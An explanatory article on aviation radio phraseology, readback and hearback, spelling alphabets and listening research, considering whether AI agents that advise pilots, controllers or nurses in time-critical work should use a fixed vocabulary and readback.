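# Fixed vocabularies and readback between AI agents and human operators

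## What a constrained communication protocol is

A constrained communication protocol is a set of rules that limits what people may say in a particular kind of work and prescribes how they must reply. The best-known example is civil aviation radio. Pilots and controllers share a noisy channel, many of them work in a second language, and a misheard number can cause a collision. They therefore use prescribed words in a set order (phraseology) and repeat the important parts back (readback). Soldiers do much the same on tactical radio. AI systems have begun to supply information and advice in such jobs, so people must decide whether these systems should follow the same rules.

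The *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, includes a complete exchange of four short transmissions. A controller gives an aircraft its altimeter setting: "G-CD QNH 1003". G-CD is the aircraft's call sign, and QNH is the air pressure, in hectopascals, that the pilot must set so that the altimeter shows height above sea level. The pilot answers "QNH 1013 G-CD", with one digit wrong. The controller replies "Negative I say again, QNH 1003", and the pilot repeats "QNH 1003 G-CD". With the wrong setting, the altimeter would have read nearly 300 feet too high, and the aircraft would have flown that much lower than its pilot believed.

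The pilot repeats the controller's message (the readback), and the controller checks the repetition against the original (the hearback). Both steps belong to a protocol with four parts: permitted words, a fixed order, a required acknowledgement and a way to repair errors.

### The four parts

The permitted words are close to a closed vocabulary, a finite list in which each word or message has one agreed meaning. ICAO's manual has 31 standard words and phrases, some with narrower definitions than an outsider would guess. "Roger" means only that the speaker has received all of the last transmission; it does not mean yes. A pilot who intends to obey says "wilco". "Standby" neither approves nor refuses anything. Controllers may say "take off" only to clear an aircraft for takeoff or to cancel that clearance, and otherwise they must say "departure" or "airborne". However, "negative" can mean "no",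 "permission not granted", "that is not correct" or "not capable", and the listener has to tell from context which.

A fixed order helps the listener know what is coming. In the exchange above, the controller put the call sign first so that the right pilot would start listening, and the pilot put it last to sign the readback. Conditional clearances, which allow a movement only after some other event, follow a stricter pattern. SKYbrary's *ICAO Standard Phraseology*, a quick guide for airline pilots, gives the order as the identification, the condition, the clearance, and a brief repeat of the condition. The condition comes both before and after the clearance because a pilot who catches only the middle of "behind landing Boeing 757, line up runway 27, behind" might roll onto an occupied runway.

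Pilots must always read back route clearances, anything that concerns entering, crossing or using a runway, and certain numbers, including altimeter settings, levels, headings and speeds. They may acknowledge other instructions more briefly, provided the reply shows that they have understood and will comply. ICAO requires stricter acknowledgement where a misunderstanding could do more harm. ICAO intends the readback to confirm that the pilot heard the clearance correctly and that the controller transmitted what they meant to, and to make sure that only the right aircraft acts on it.

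Error correction also has set phrases, which depend on how the error is noticed. *SERA.14075 Exchange of communications*, a UK Civil Aviation Authority rule, sets them out in British law. Speakers who notice their own mistake say "correction", repeat the last correct phrase and continue with the right version. Listeners in doubt say "say again", and can ask for just the part before or after a given word. A controller who hears a faulty readback says "negative I say again" and repeats the items that were wrong. Without these phrases, readback could still reveal errors, but both parties would have to improvise the correction on a busy frequency.

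### AI agents, operators and overseers

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the message is complete. This procedure does not limit the model to an approved list of sentences. Engineers can add such a limit, for instance with constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break a given grammar.

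An AI agent is a system that works on a task through a series of actions, with little or no human direction between them. Agents today are usually built around a language model, and they may read sensor data, run other programs and send messages. The operator is the person, such as a pilot, a controller or a nurse on a ward, who works with the agent in real time and acts on its messages or gives it orders. An overseer is anyone responsible for checking the agent, either during the work or from a transcript months later. The same person may be both operator and overseer.

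Work is time-critical when the operator has seconds, or at most a few minutes, to understand a message and act on it. The restriction to time-critical work matters because a readback is of little use to someone reading an AI-written report at a desk, who can reread an odd sentence, look up a figure or ask for a rewrite. A crew on final approach can't comfortably do any of that.

### Errors of transmission and errors of decision

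A message can be wrong before it is sent, or the receiver can mishear or misread it, which is a transmission error. The pilot who heard 1013 made a transmission error, and the hearback caught it. *Read-back or Hear-back* lists a case from 21 March 2022 among events in which a faulty readback went uncorrected. One Airbus A320 was flying level at about 36,000 feet when another descended past its assigned level and came too close. A conflict alert prompted the controller to repeat the assigned level several times, but the crew did not answer.

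In a decision error, the message is received correctly, but it was the wrong message to send. Suppose the controller had taken the pressure from an old weather report, and the true figure was 993. The controller sends 1003, the pilot reads back 1003, and the controller notices no error during the hearback. The aircraft is again almost 300 feet lower than its pilot thinks. A readback can expose a slip of the tongue, because the controller hears the unintended number come back, but it can't expose a wrong number that the controller meant to send.

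The same distinction applies to AI. A language model that follows the phraseology perfectly can still tell a pilot to turn the wrong way. Evidence that a protocol reduces mishearing is therefore not evidence that it improves an agent's advice, and the two questions need separate answers.

Some failures fit neither category. According to SKYbrary, one of the most common causes of European "level busts", in which an aircraft leaves its assigned level, is a correct readback followed by the wrong action. The controller gives the right instruction and the pilot hears it correctly, but someone then sets the wrong number.

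### How the phrases came about

Aviation took the practice of using agreed radio words from shipping. According to an ICAO history of its telecommunications rules, a radio conference in Washington adopted the first internationally recognised civilian spelling alphabet in 1927, for ships. Civil aviation used a revised version (Amsterdam, Baltimore, Casablanca) until the Second World War, when the Allied forces introduced Able, Baker, Charlie. ICAO adopted the Allied alphabet in 1946. It worked badly in South America, where many listeners did not recognise the English words, so ICAO approved a second alphabet for that region, which began Ana, Brazil, Coco. Crews who flew both in South America and elsewhere could then confuse the two.

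In 1947 another conference, in Atlantic City, handed the procedures for aeronautical radio to ICAO and other aviation bodies. ICAO's Council adopted the resulting standards, Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, on 30 May 1949. Jean-Paul Vinay, a linguist at the Université de Montréal, was then testing sounds and words for a single spelling alphabet. The words had to be in use in English, French and Spanish, easy to pronounce and free of bad associations. ICAO adopted the result in 1951, but users complained immediately and some went back to Able Baker. Further tests with speakers from 31 countries found other faults besides listeners confusing Delta, Nectar, Victor and Extra. ICAO replaced five words, and the present alphabet came into force on 1 March 1956. Specialists had followed sensible principles and consulted every member government, but they still had to correct the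 list after people used it. Anyone who drafts a list of messages for an AI agent should probably expect to do the same.

ICAO still maintains and revises the phraseology in Annex 10 and in its procedures for air traffic management. In 2007, for example, it shortened "affirmative" to "affirm" because the longer word could be mistaken for "negative" on a poor channel, according to *Subtle Changes That Could Go Unnoticed* by BAAI, Malta's accident investigation body.

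Military brevity codes, which have a separate history, are single code words that each stand for a longer agreed message. An early joint list, the US and British *Fighter Director Vocabulary*, served controllers who guided fighters by radio from ships or from the shore. In it, "angels" meant height in thousands of feet and "bandit" meant an identified enemy aircraft. Both words keep much the same core meaning in the current American manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), published by the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA). ALSSA maintains the list for the US armed services, which all agree to the meanings, and forwards changes to NATO. The codes are meant only to shorten messages, not to hide them from an enemy. ALSSA has published thirteen editions since April 1997, lately one every two or three years, so the list is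 closed at any given time but changes fairly often over a career.

### One warning, written two ways

Suppose an AI agent watches the traffic around an airliner and speaks to the crew. Another aircraft is four miles away and the two are closing at 480 knots, which leaves 30 seconds. An agent free to choose its words might produce this:

> There seems to be another aircraft about four miles off to your left that will cross ahead of you at around your altitude, although its altitude readings have been jumping about and it may be lower than it looks, so you may want to think about turning right to 40 or so fairly soon.

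The same warning, modelled on the phrases that controllers use for avoiding action, would run:

> Fastair 345, turn right immediately, heading 040, traffic 10 o'clock, 4 miles, crossing left to right, same level.

In the free version, the crew hears 46 words before the one that tells them to turn. At an ordinary speaking pace, that takes about 18 of their 30 seconds. "Fairly soon" leaves them to judge the urgency, whereas ICAO reserves "immediately" for cases where safety requires immediate action. A pilot can also hear "to 40" as "two 40" and turn to 240, nearly the opposite direction. Standard phraseology avoids this by placing the word "heading" directly before the digits. The crew can also read the fixed version back ("right heading 040, Fastair 345"), and the agent could compare the readback with its own message item by item.

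But the fixed message drops the free version's warning that the other aircraft's altitude was in doubt and might have been lower than it looked. A crew that knew this would be more cautious about descending to get clear. The fixed message gives "same level" as fact because its format has no field for an uncertain reading. The designers could add one, but only if they had anticipated the case. And if turning right was a mistake, the fixed message only gets the wrong instruction to the crew sooner.

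### AI in American air traffic control in late 2026

No deployment so far has required the choice. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, gave the company Air Space Intelligence a contract for software that plans traffic. The contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million, according to Nextgov's *FAA awards software and AI contract* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's official announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), covers two products. Flow Management Data and Services replaces the decades-old system that the FAA's national command center uses to balance the number of flights against the capacity to handle them. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART, uses AI to predict congestion and adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. FLYING reported before the award that the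 FAA intended SMART solely for planning and prediction, not for separating aircraft or controlling them in real time.

The FAA launched SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September and announced on 10 November that it would extend it to all 22 of its en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how recommendations are reviewed. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and send proposals to the command center in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. The FAA says the system helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety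 evaluation, training and oversight, including questions about a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after launch, without addressing their questions about testing and training in the announcement.

Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, a private company that runs contract towers for the FAA, announced plans on 1 December to adopt ZEE, an AI model from the aircraft maker Archer Aviation. Midwest operates more than 100 facilities in the United States and abroad. *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff will use the model after the event, to search radio transcripts and match them with surveillance data for investigations, quality reviews and training. The companies have given no timeline. A related Archer project, real-time transcription of controllers' transmissions in the navigation app ForeFlight, is closer to live radio use.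 It is intended partly to help private pilots notice readback errors, and the AI only transcribes speech and does not compose instructions.

Officials insist that AI will assist controllers, not replace them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace", as Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026), with AI that supplies information and leaves operational decisions to people. FAA officials gave the same assurance in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). These assurances don't settle how an assistant should word its messages, such as a warning it might one day give a controller half a minute before a conflict.

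Constraining those words helps because people under pressure understand a message better when they know what to expect. Phil Vabre, a retired controller with more than 32 years' experience, said of human speakers in Flight Safety Australia's *On the same frequency* that standard phrases let each side know what information will come and in what order, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. Engineers can also test a finite list of messages in advance, and a readback is easier to check against a fixed form. However, no list covers everything. ICAO acknowledges this about its own phraseology and requires pilots and controllers to be proficient in plain language, the ordinary wording they use when no prescribed phrase fits. An agent confined to the list may have to omit an important detail or send the nearest permitted message instead of the true one, and the resulting message will sound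 as authoritative as a correct one.

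## Why a small, fixed vocabulary is easier to hear correctly

On a poor channel, a listener usually misses some sounds and has to guess them from what the speaker could have said. Miller's textbook *Language and Communication* (1951) illustrates this with consonant-vowel-consonant syllables. With 25 consonants and 20 vowels, there are 12,500 such syllables, of which roughly 2,000 are English words. If the speaker might have said any syllable, a listener who catches the first two sounds has a 1 in 25 chance of guessing the final consonant. If the speaker can only have said a real word, the chance rises to about 1 in 4.

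A pilot who knows the standard phrases can rule out many real words as well as non-words. When a controller says "turn", the next word is almost certainly "left" or "right", so even if static hides most of it, the pilot may still hear enough to tell which it was. Miller gives this as the reason armed forces insist on a small standard vocabulary.

### How much the listener needs to hear

Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon developed at Bell Labs in the late 1940s, measures how much information a listener needs to identify a message. Picking out one of N equally likely messages takes log2 N bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half of the remaining messages. A listener needs 1 bit to identify one of 2 messages and 8 bits to identify one of 256, because halving 256 eight times leaves 1.

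A list of 256 messages is 128 times as long as a list of two, but identifying a message from it takes only eight times as much information. Trimming a long list therefore helps very little. Cutting 256 messages to 200 saves about a third of a bit per message. To make messages noticeably easier to hear, designers have to cut the list to about a quarter of its length.

Miller, Heise and Lichten tested the idea in an experiment published in 1951. Listeners heard one-syllable English words against noise. In all but one condition, they had a list of the possible words, which contained 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 256 words. In the remaining condition they had no list, and the speaker drew on about 1,000 words. The longer the list, the louder the speech had to be relative to the noise for listeners to score equally well.

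*Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition* (Boothroyd and Nittrouer, 1988) gives two figures from those results. Listeners recognised half the words at a signal-to-noise ratio of -14 decibels when the list had 2 words, and at -4 decibels when it had 256. Both figures are corrected for lucky guesses, since a listener who hears nothing would still be right half the time with a two-word list.

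A signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the speech power divided by the noise power. At -14 decibels the noise has about 25 times the power of the speech, and at -4 decibels about 2.5 times. This 10-decibel difference means that a listener choosing between 2 words could tolerate ten times as much noise as one choosing among 256 and do equally well. The list doubles seven times between 2 and 256 words, so each doubling required about 1.4 decibels more on average, or some 40% more speech power.

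All of this gain depends on the listener knowing which messages are possible. The experiment used the same kind of words throughout and changed only what listeners knew about the alternatives. If engineers use constrained decoding to limit an AI agent to 50 messages, but nobody trains the operator to expect only those 50, the operator will hear them no better than any other short sentences.

Later testers of radio equipment had to allow for this effect. Webster (1972), in *Compendium of Speech Testing Material and Typical Noise Spectra*, warned the US Navy that repeated scores on a single list of 50 words were typically as much as 50 percentage points higher than scores on five such lists. The same radio could look good or bad depending on how many words the tester used. Part of a gap this large probably came from practice with the words.

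### Predictable messages and rare ones

In real work, some messages are more likely than others, which makes most messages even easier to hear correctly. Redundancy is the share of a message that the rules and habits of the language already determine. Shannon estimated it at about 50% for ordinary language, according to Exploratorium's *Shannon's Communication Theory* (1996). In 1952, F. C. Frick and W. H. Sumby estimated it at about 96% for the language of airport control towers. If these estimates are right, a control-tower message carries about a twelfth of the information of ordinary language of the same length, and the listener can predict nearly all of the message.

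This redundancy has not eliminated misunderstandings. *Misunderstandings in ATC Communication* reports that they occur at an alarming rate in air traffic radio, even though the speakers are trained and their talk is highly organised and limited to a narrow subject. It cites an analysis of more than 12,000 American incident reports, over 73% of which showed some problem in passing on information. People file these reports when something has gone wrong, so the figure isn't the error rate of ordinary transmissions, but it suggests that a restricted language still leaves many errors for other safeguards to catch.

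The expectations that help a listener recognize common messages can also make them mishear rare ones. A message that comes up once in a thousand transmissions carries about 10 bits (log2 1,000), compared with 8 bits for each message on an evenly used list of 256. Boothroyd and Nittrouer cite an earlier experiment in which listeners needed 4 decibels more for each tenfold drop in how often a word occurs in the language. An emergency warning is usually among the rarest messages on its list, so it is harder to hear than the length of the list would suggest, and easier to mistake for the routine message the listener expected. An agent that sends "traffic" calls all day and "turn right immediately" twice a year will have this problem. A shorter list won't remove it, but rehearsal might, because it makes the rare message familiar.

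### Several small choices instead of one large one

A sender can split one hard choice among many messages into several easier ones. Irwin Pollack, who studied message procedures for bad channels, reported in 1958 that a series of choices among few alternatives worked better than repeating one choice among many. With 256 possible messages, for example, the sender could give each its own code word and say it twice, or say two different words, each from a list of 16. Since 16 × 16 = 256, the two words can identify any of the messages, and each requires only 4 bits. Both procedures take the time of two words, but repeating the code word makes the listener choose among all 256 both times.

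Miller makes a similar point about speech. A language with only two sounds would need three in a row to name each of eight objects, while a language with eight sounds would need just one. The two-sound language would be slower but more dependable, because two sounds are easy to tell apart.

In aviation phraseology, an instruction such as "turn right immediately, heading 040" requires the listener to recognise one of a few manoeuvres, then one of two directions, and then a number. Because the order is fixed, the listener knows which short list applies to the next word. An agent that used only approved words but in any order would lose much of this benefit.

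### The words must also sound different

The alphabet has only 26 letters (4.7 bits each), yet people often mishear them. Moser (1959), in *The Evolution and Rationale of the ICAO Word-Spelling Alphabet*, puts B, C, D, E, G, P, T, V and Z in one large group of letters that listeners confuse, and A, H, J and K in another. Spelling alphabets replace each letter with a word, which leaves the number of items unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from the sounds.

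Noise limits how many different sounds a listener can use. Miller calculates this limit for loudness. If a signal has up to 100 units of energy and the noise has 2, the listener can tell apart (100 + 2)/2 = 51 levels. If the noise rises to 10 units, only (100 + 10)/10 = 11 levels remain. A vocabulary for a noisy channel must therefore be small, and its words must differ widely.

Moser's group at Ohio State University tested the 1952 version of ICAO's alphabet against the older Able, Baker, Charlie alphabet. Speakers from six NATO countries recorded groups of three code words, and American and foreign listeners heard them in noise 5 to 16 decibels louder than the speech. Both groups of listeners did significantly better with the ICAO words, even though both alphabets had 26 words.

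When the researchers tried to improve the ICAO list further, they had to score each word on both how often listeners recognised it and how often they reported it when the speaker had said something else. The alphabet as a whole worked better with "foxtrot" for F than with "football". Listeners recognised "football" slightly more often, but they also reported it when they had heard "hotel" or "victor". The researchers replaced three words and scores rose. They replaced three more, and the new version did worse than the one before because it introduced more confusions than it removed, some of them between words that nobody had suspected. Moser compared the work to pushing a dent out of a celluloid ball, which leaves a smaller dent somewhere else. NATS, the British air traffic control company, similarly says in its history of the alphabet that changing one word meant reconsidering all of them.

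Some words in the finished alphabet are still much easier to recognise than others. Cunningham and Sheldon (1963), in *Intelligibility of the Phonetic Alphabet When Masked by Random White Noise*, trained thirty US Air Force personnel for 15 minutes a day over ten days and tested them each day in heavy noise. The listeners correctly identified 70% of 24,000 spoken code words. They recognised "November" 91% of the time but "India" only 29%, most often mistaking it for "Juliet". The eight best words tended to have more syllables than the eight worst. The study used one voice and one noise level, so the exact percentages would change under other conditions, but the earlier Ohio State tests had found much the same confusions among "India", "Juliet" and "Zulu".

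In *Testing the November Alfa Tango Oscar Spelling Alphabet*, Edwards tried to find such confusions without using listeners. He wrote each code word in phonetic symbols and counted how many symbols must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn it into another. By this measure "toffee" and "coffee" are one step apart. The present alphabet scored fairly well, but the results did not agree closely with the published listening tests, and Edwards concluded that the method might be of little use. Designers would therefore need to test spoken messages for an AI agent on people too, in the noise where the messages will be used.

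### Why numbers remain hard to hear

There are only ten digits, and a single digit is easy to recognise. In another of Miller, Heise and Lichten's comparisons, nonsense syllables had to be 17 decibels stronger than digits for listeners to get half of them right. But safety-critical messages contain strings of digits, and every digit has to be right.

In Boothroyd and Nittrouer's model, a listener who recognises each part of a message with probability p gets the whole message with probability p^j, where j is the number of parts that are effectively independent. This equals the actual number of parts when they are unrelated, and is smaller when one part helps the listener guess the next. In their experiments, predictable four-word sentences behaved as if they had about 2.5 independent words in light noise and about 1.6 in heavy noise. A set phrase benefits in this way, since someone who catches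 "line up" can usually supply "and wait".

A phraseology can make the word "heading" nearly impossible to miss, but it gives no such help with the digits that follow. Cunningham and Sheldon's listeners recognised the ten digits 78% of the time on average. If that rate held independently for each digit of a three-digit heading, they would get the whole heading right about 47% of the time (0.78³).

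*ATC/Pilot Voice Communications* (Prinzo and Britton, 1993) reviews an analysis of 417 hazardous incidents in which someone misheard, misunderstood or misspoke a number. About 90% involved altitudes, flight levels or headings.

Special pronunciations of the digits have had mixed results. Cunningham and Sheldon used the Air Force forms, and their listeners correctly recognised "fo-wer" 94% of the time but "tree" and "nin-er" only 63% of the time each. Moser had found in a separate study that the ordinary "three" and "nine" were easier to recognise. Prescribed forms can therefore be worse than ordinary ones, so designers need to test them. The same problem applies to a voice agent that reads out drug doses or headings, even if its list of phrases is short.

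### Each phrase needs a single meaning

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on the runway at Los Rodeos airport, Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM crew, lined up at the end of the runway, needed separate permissions for their route after departure and for take-off. The controller gave them the route in a message that included the words "right turn after take-off". The co-pilot read it back and added "we are now at take-off". The captain had already begun the take-off run. The controller seems to have thought the aircraft was waiting in position, since he answered "OK" and then told the crew to stand by. The crew of the other 747, a Pan Am aircraft still on the runway, spoke at the same moment, and the two transmissions blocked each other in the KLM cockpit.

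The accident shows how a word can be heard clearly and still mislead. "Take-off" appeared in a message that did not permit a take-off, and then in a reply that could describe either a place or an action. Aviation authorities later adopted the present restriction on the term. Under that rule, the route message would have said "departure", and any pilot who heard "take-off" would know that it concerned permission to go. The accident isn't a clean test of the rule, because the captain began the take-off without a clearance and the blocked transmission hid the controller's instruction to wait.

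American controllers ran into a quieter version of the problem. For decades they told pilots to "position and hold", meaning that the aircraft should enter the runway and wait there. Elsewhere controllers used ICAO's phrase, "line up and wait", and the "holding position" was a point short of the runway. A visiting pilot could therefore connect the American instruction with the wrong side of the runway's edge. The FAA adopted "line up and wait" on 30 September 2010. The old phrase had one meaning for American controllers and was no harder to hear than the new one. Its fault was that pilots trained in other countries knew a similar phrase with a different meaning. An agent's messages could fail in the same way if a hospital, say, used a word on the list in a local sense of its own. (Designers have reworded cockpit collision alerts, too, after crews misinterpreted them.)

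### What remains when the message is on a screen

Text on a working display reaches the reader with almost no noise, so the ten-decibel advantage of a short list matters little. The reader can see every letter of an unexpected word as easily as those of an expected one. Evidence from noisy radio is therefore a poor argument for restricting the vocabulary of an agent that only writes. Some other benefits of a fixed vocabulary may apply to text, but they need separate evidence.

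Faster reading is the least certain benefit. The free-text warning about crossing traffic in the first section has 54 words, and the fixed-vocabulary version has 18. At four words a second, an ordinary reading pace, the first takes over 13 seconds and the second less than 5. But the time saving comes from brevity and from putting the instruction first. A model could do both without a fixed vocabulary by writing "Turn right now to heading 040, aircraft crossing from your left". To show that a fixed vocabulary speeds up reading, researchers would have to compare it with free text of the same length and order.

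W. E. Hick found in 1952 that people took longer to respond to one of several lights when there were more possible lights, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number. If reading a warning partly means recognising which of a few known situations has come up, a short list of warnings should save time too. This support is indirect, because Hick's subjects pressed keys in answer to lights, which is a different task from reading a sentence with numbers in it. A known format probably helps most when operators have time only for a glance, because they know where on the line to look for the number.

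The benefit of giving each phrase a single meaning carries over almost completely from speech to text. "Position and hold" and "we are now at take-off" would have been just as ambiguous in print. The evidence comes from accidents and the changes authorities made to prevent more, rather than from controlled comparisons, so it doesn't show how many errors a single-meaning rule prevents. Still, the rule doesn't depend on sound to work, and this is the strongest reason to control the wording of an agent that writes to its operator.

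The advantage of easier error detection carries over only partly from speech to text. Only about 2,000 of Miller's 12,500 syllables are words, so a fault that swapped one syllable for another at random would produce a non-word about 84% of the time, and a reader would notice. With a short list of permitted phrases, nearly every accidental change gives something off the list, which software can flag. Numbers lack this protection, because changing one digit of 1003 may give 1013, which looks equally valid. The check also works only if errors can fall outside the list. When constrained decoding forces every output into a permitted form, a model that has gone wrong will still produce a permitted message, and its wording won't reveal the error to the operator or the software.

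How much a fixed vocabulary helps depends on the channel. It should give the full benefit found in the radio experiments when an agent speaks over an engine, an alarm or other voices. If the agent writes on a quiet display, the main benefit is control over meaning, and designers can use a longer list.

### The cost of learning and recalling the list

Operators need training to get these gains. Moser's listeners practised for about twelve hours to become fully familiar with two alphabets of 26 words, in noise and in several accents. Results improved in a later round of tests partly because listeners then had only one alphabet to keep in mind instead of two. A nurse or pilot who works with agents from two suppliers, each with its own phrases, would have to keep two vocabularies in mind, as the listeners did in the first round. Webster says that crews of talkers and listeners need weeks of training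 for tests that use 1,000 words.

Even trained people depart from the prescribed wording. Flight Safety Foundation (1997) reported on an analysis that compared recorded radio traffic with the official phraseology. The analysis found at least one departure in 40% of the elements in controllers' messages and 59% of those in pilots' messages, often a missing key word. Most of these were presumably harmless, since the other party knew what to expect. But speakers who drop "heading" or "flight level" remove the cue that tells the listener which kind of number is coming.

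An AI agent can use the exact wording every time, however long the list, so remembering it is only hard for the human operator. It is less hard if the operator only has to understand the messages, because recognising a phrase is easier than recalling it. A list used only for the agent's warnings could therefore be longer than one the operator must also speak. Readback reduces how much longer it can be, because the operator must then say the critical words aloud, under pressure, in a form the agent can check.

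## How readback catches errors, and which ones it misses

Readback is a loop of sending, repeating, checking and acting, and errors can get through at every stage.

The pilot may just say "roger" instead of repeating the message, and a pilot who misheard it will say "roger" as readily as one who heard it correctly. On busy frequencies, some pilots only click the microphone button.

If the pilot repeats only part of the message, the controller can check only that part. *Failure to Communicate* (Wilson, 2016) describes a controller who cleared a Learjet to climb to 14,000 feet and then gave it a heading of "two zero zero". The pilot read back "two zero zero" and climbed to 20,000 feet. The digits were right, but the pilot had left out the word "heading", so the controller could not tell that the pilot had mistaken the heading for an altitude.

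The controller may also fail to notice a wrong readback. In February 1989, a controller cleared a Boeing 747 down to 2,400 feet on its approach to Kuala Lumpur. The crew took "two four" for "to four" and understood 400 feet. They read back the wrong altitude, the controller did not correct them, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Controllers often speak up only when a readback is wrong, so pilots can't tell from silence whether the controller agreed or was too busy to listen. Pilots often take the silence for acceptance, but Wilson advises them to ask for confirmation.

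Sometimes the wrong crew reads back the clearance. In May 2004 the pilot of a Piper Seminole, a small twin-engined aircraft, read back a descent to 5,200 feet that the controller had meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign. The Seminole hit rising ground in California at 5,500 feet, and both people on board died. The controller has to check the call sign as well as the clearance to catch an error like this.

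Finally, the pilot may read the message back correctly and then do something else, as in the level busts described in the first section. The controller has finished checking the readback by then, so only later evidence, such as the aircraft's track on radar, will reveal the mistake.

### Why checking is easier than hearing

The controller's part of the loop is easier than the pilot's in one respect. The pilot has to work out which of many possible messages the controller sent, while the controller already knows the message and only has to judge whether the readback matches it. Egan, Clarke and Carterette stressed this difference in *On the Transmission and Confirmation of Messages in Noise* (1956). In the terms of the previous section, a pilot choosing among 256 equally likely messages needs 8 bits of information, while the controller's yes-or-no judgement needs at most 1. A controller can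 therefore often check a readback on a channel too noisy for someone who didn't already know the message to write it down.

A controller can mistakenly accept a wrong readback, which lets the error through, or reject a correct one, which only causes a repetition. Querying every doubtful readback will catch more errors but use more airtime, which other aircraft may need. How well readback works therefore depends partly on how willing the controller is to ask again.

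### How many errors get through

A simple model puts the steps together. Let p be the probability that the pilot makes a transmission error. Let r be the probability that such an error shows in the readback, and h the probability that the controller then catches it. The loop catches an error only if both things happen, which has probability rh. The probability that a message produces an undetected error is therefore:

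p(1 − rh)

As an illustration, if errors occur in 1% of messages (p = 0.01), 90% of those errors show in the readback (r = 0.9), and the controller catches 60% of the ones that show (h = 0.6), the undetected error rate is 0.01 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.0046. That is 46 undetected errors in every 10,000 messages, compared with 100 without readback. Of the 46, 10 never showed in a readback, and the controller missed the other 36.

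Since r and h multiply, a low value of either limits how many errors the loop catches. If controllers caught every wrong readback, 10 errors would still remain. If every error showed in a readback but controllers caught only 60% of them, 40 would remain.

An error undetected in this sense need not cause harm. The pilot may realise that the instruction makes no sense, or the controller may see the aircraft turning the wrong way. The model also wrongly treats all errors as equally easy to catch.

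### What recordings of real traffic show

Four studies of recorded radio traffic, all done for the FAA, give some idea of the real values. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours of tape from eight en route centers. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covers 48 hours from ten airport towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers 48 hours from eight approach control facilities, which handle aircraft climbing away from airports or descending towards them. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of en route traffic recorded in June 2016.

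| Recordings | Clearances and instructions | Full readbacks | Readback errors | Errors controllers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 3,576 | 71% | 27 (0.76%) | 24 (89%) |
| Tower, 1994 | 8,444 | 28% | 19 (0.23%) | 12 (63%) |
| Approach control, 1996 | 9,409 | 60% | 81 (0.86%) | 49 (60%) |
| Kansas City, 2017 | 1,169 | 74% | 9 (0.77%) | 7 (78%) |

Pilots read back something wrong in fewer than 1% of messages in all four studies. That rate is less reassuring over a working day, because an error went uncorrected about once every hour and a half of tape on approach control, once every seven hours in the towers, and once every sixteen hours in the 1993 en route recordings.

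The illustrative value of h, 0.6, is close to what tower and approach controllers achieved and well below the en route figures. But some of these percentages are based on very few errors. Controllers in the Kansas City recordings missed two of nine errors, which is compatible with a long-run miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

Analysts can hear on a recording that a pilot misunderstood only if the pilot says something wrong, so the error rates in the table correspond to p × r, not p. With the illustrative values, p × r is 0.9%. Estimating p requires guessing how many errors were hidden behind a "roger" or a partial readback.

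If pilots misheard equally often regardless of how they replied, and a partial readback had an even chance of including the misheard item, r would be about 0.77 for the 1993 en route recordings, 0.73 for approach control and 0.47 for the towers, all lower than the illustrative 0.9. The model would then give about 31 undetected errors per 10,000 messages en route, 34 in the towers and 66 on approach control. En route and in the towers, about three quarters of these errors would not appear in a readback, so fuller readbacks would help more there than more attentive controllers.

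The tower estimate is probably too high. Tower pilots mostly left out the readback after very short messages such as "contact ground", which are hard to get wrong. They read back only 8% of messages with one piece of information, but about three quarters of those with five or more.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix compared the 1996 approach control results with recordings from five facilities about eight years later, and found that pilots' full readbacks had risen from 60% to more than 82%. If controllers still caught 60% of wrong readbacks, the share of misheard messages that went uncaught would have fallen from about 56% to 50% or slightly less. Controllers would have to catch more of the wrong readbacks they hear to bring that share much lower.

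### Longer messages

In the 1993 en route recordings, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but 26% of the readback errors. The error rate doubled from 0.7% for clearances with three pieces to 1.4% for those with four. Cardosi concluded that a controller should put no more than four pieces of information in an en route message that the pilot isn't expecting.

Approach control showed a similar but less regular pattern. Pilots made errors in 0.7% of readbacks of one-piece messages and 3.6% of readbacks of five-piece messages, but the rate fell for longer ones. The two studies also used different rules for counting pieces of information. "Heading 250" counted as two pieces in the approach control study, because a pilot might mistake it for a speed, but an equivalent instruction counted as one in the en route study.

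Message length made little difference in the towers. Pilots read back, in whole or in part, 80% of messages with nine or more pieces of information, and made no errors in those readbacks. Cardosi suggests that tower pilots usually know what to expect from airport procedures, recorded information and the controller's instructions to others. The Kansas City study did not break errors down by length.

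Recordings alone cannot show that message length causes errors, because the cause might be the difficult situations in which controllers send long messages. A 1993 flight simulation by Morrow and Rodvold, described by Cardosi and colleagues, is better evidence. Pilots made more wrong readbacks and asked for clarification more often after one message with four commands than after two messages with two commands each.

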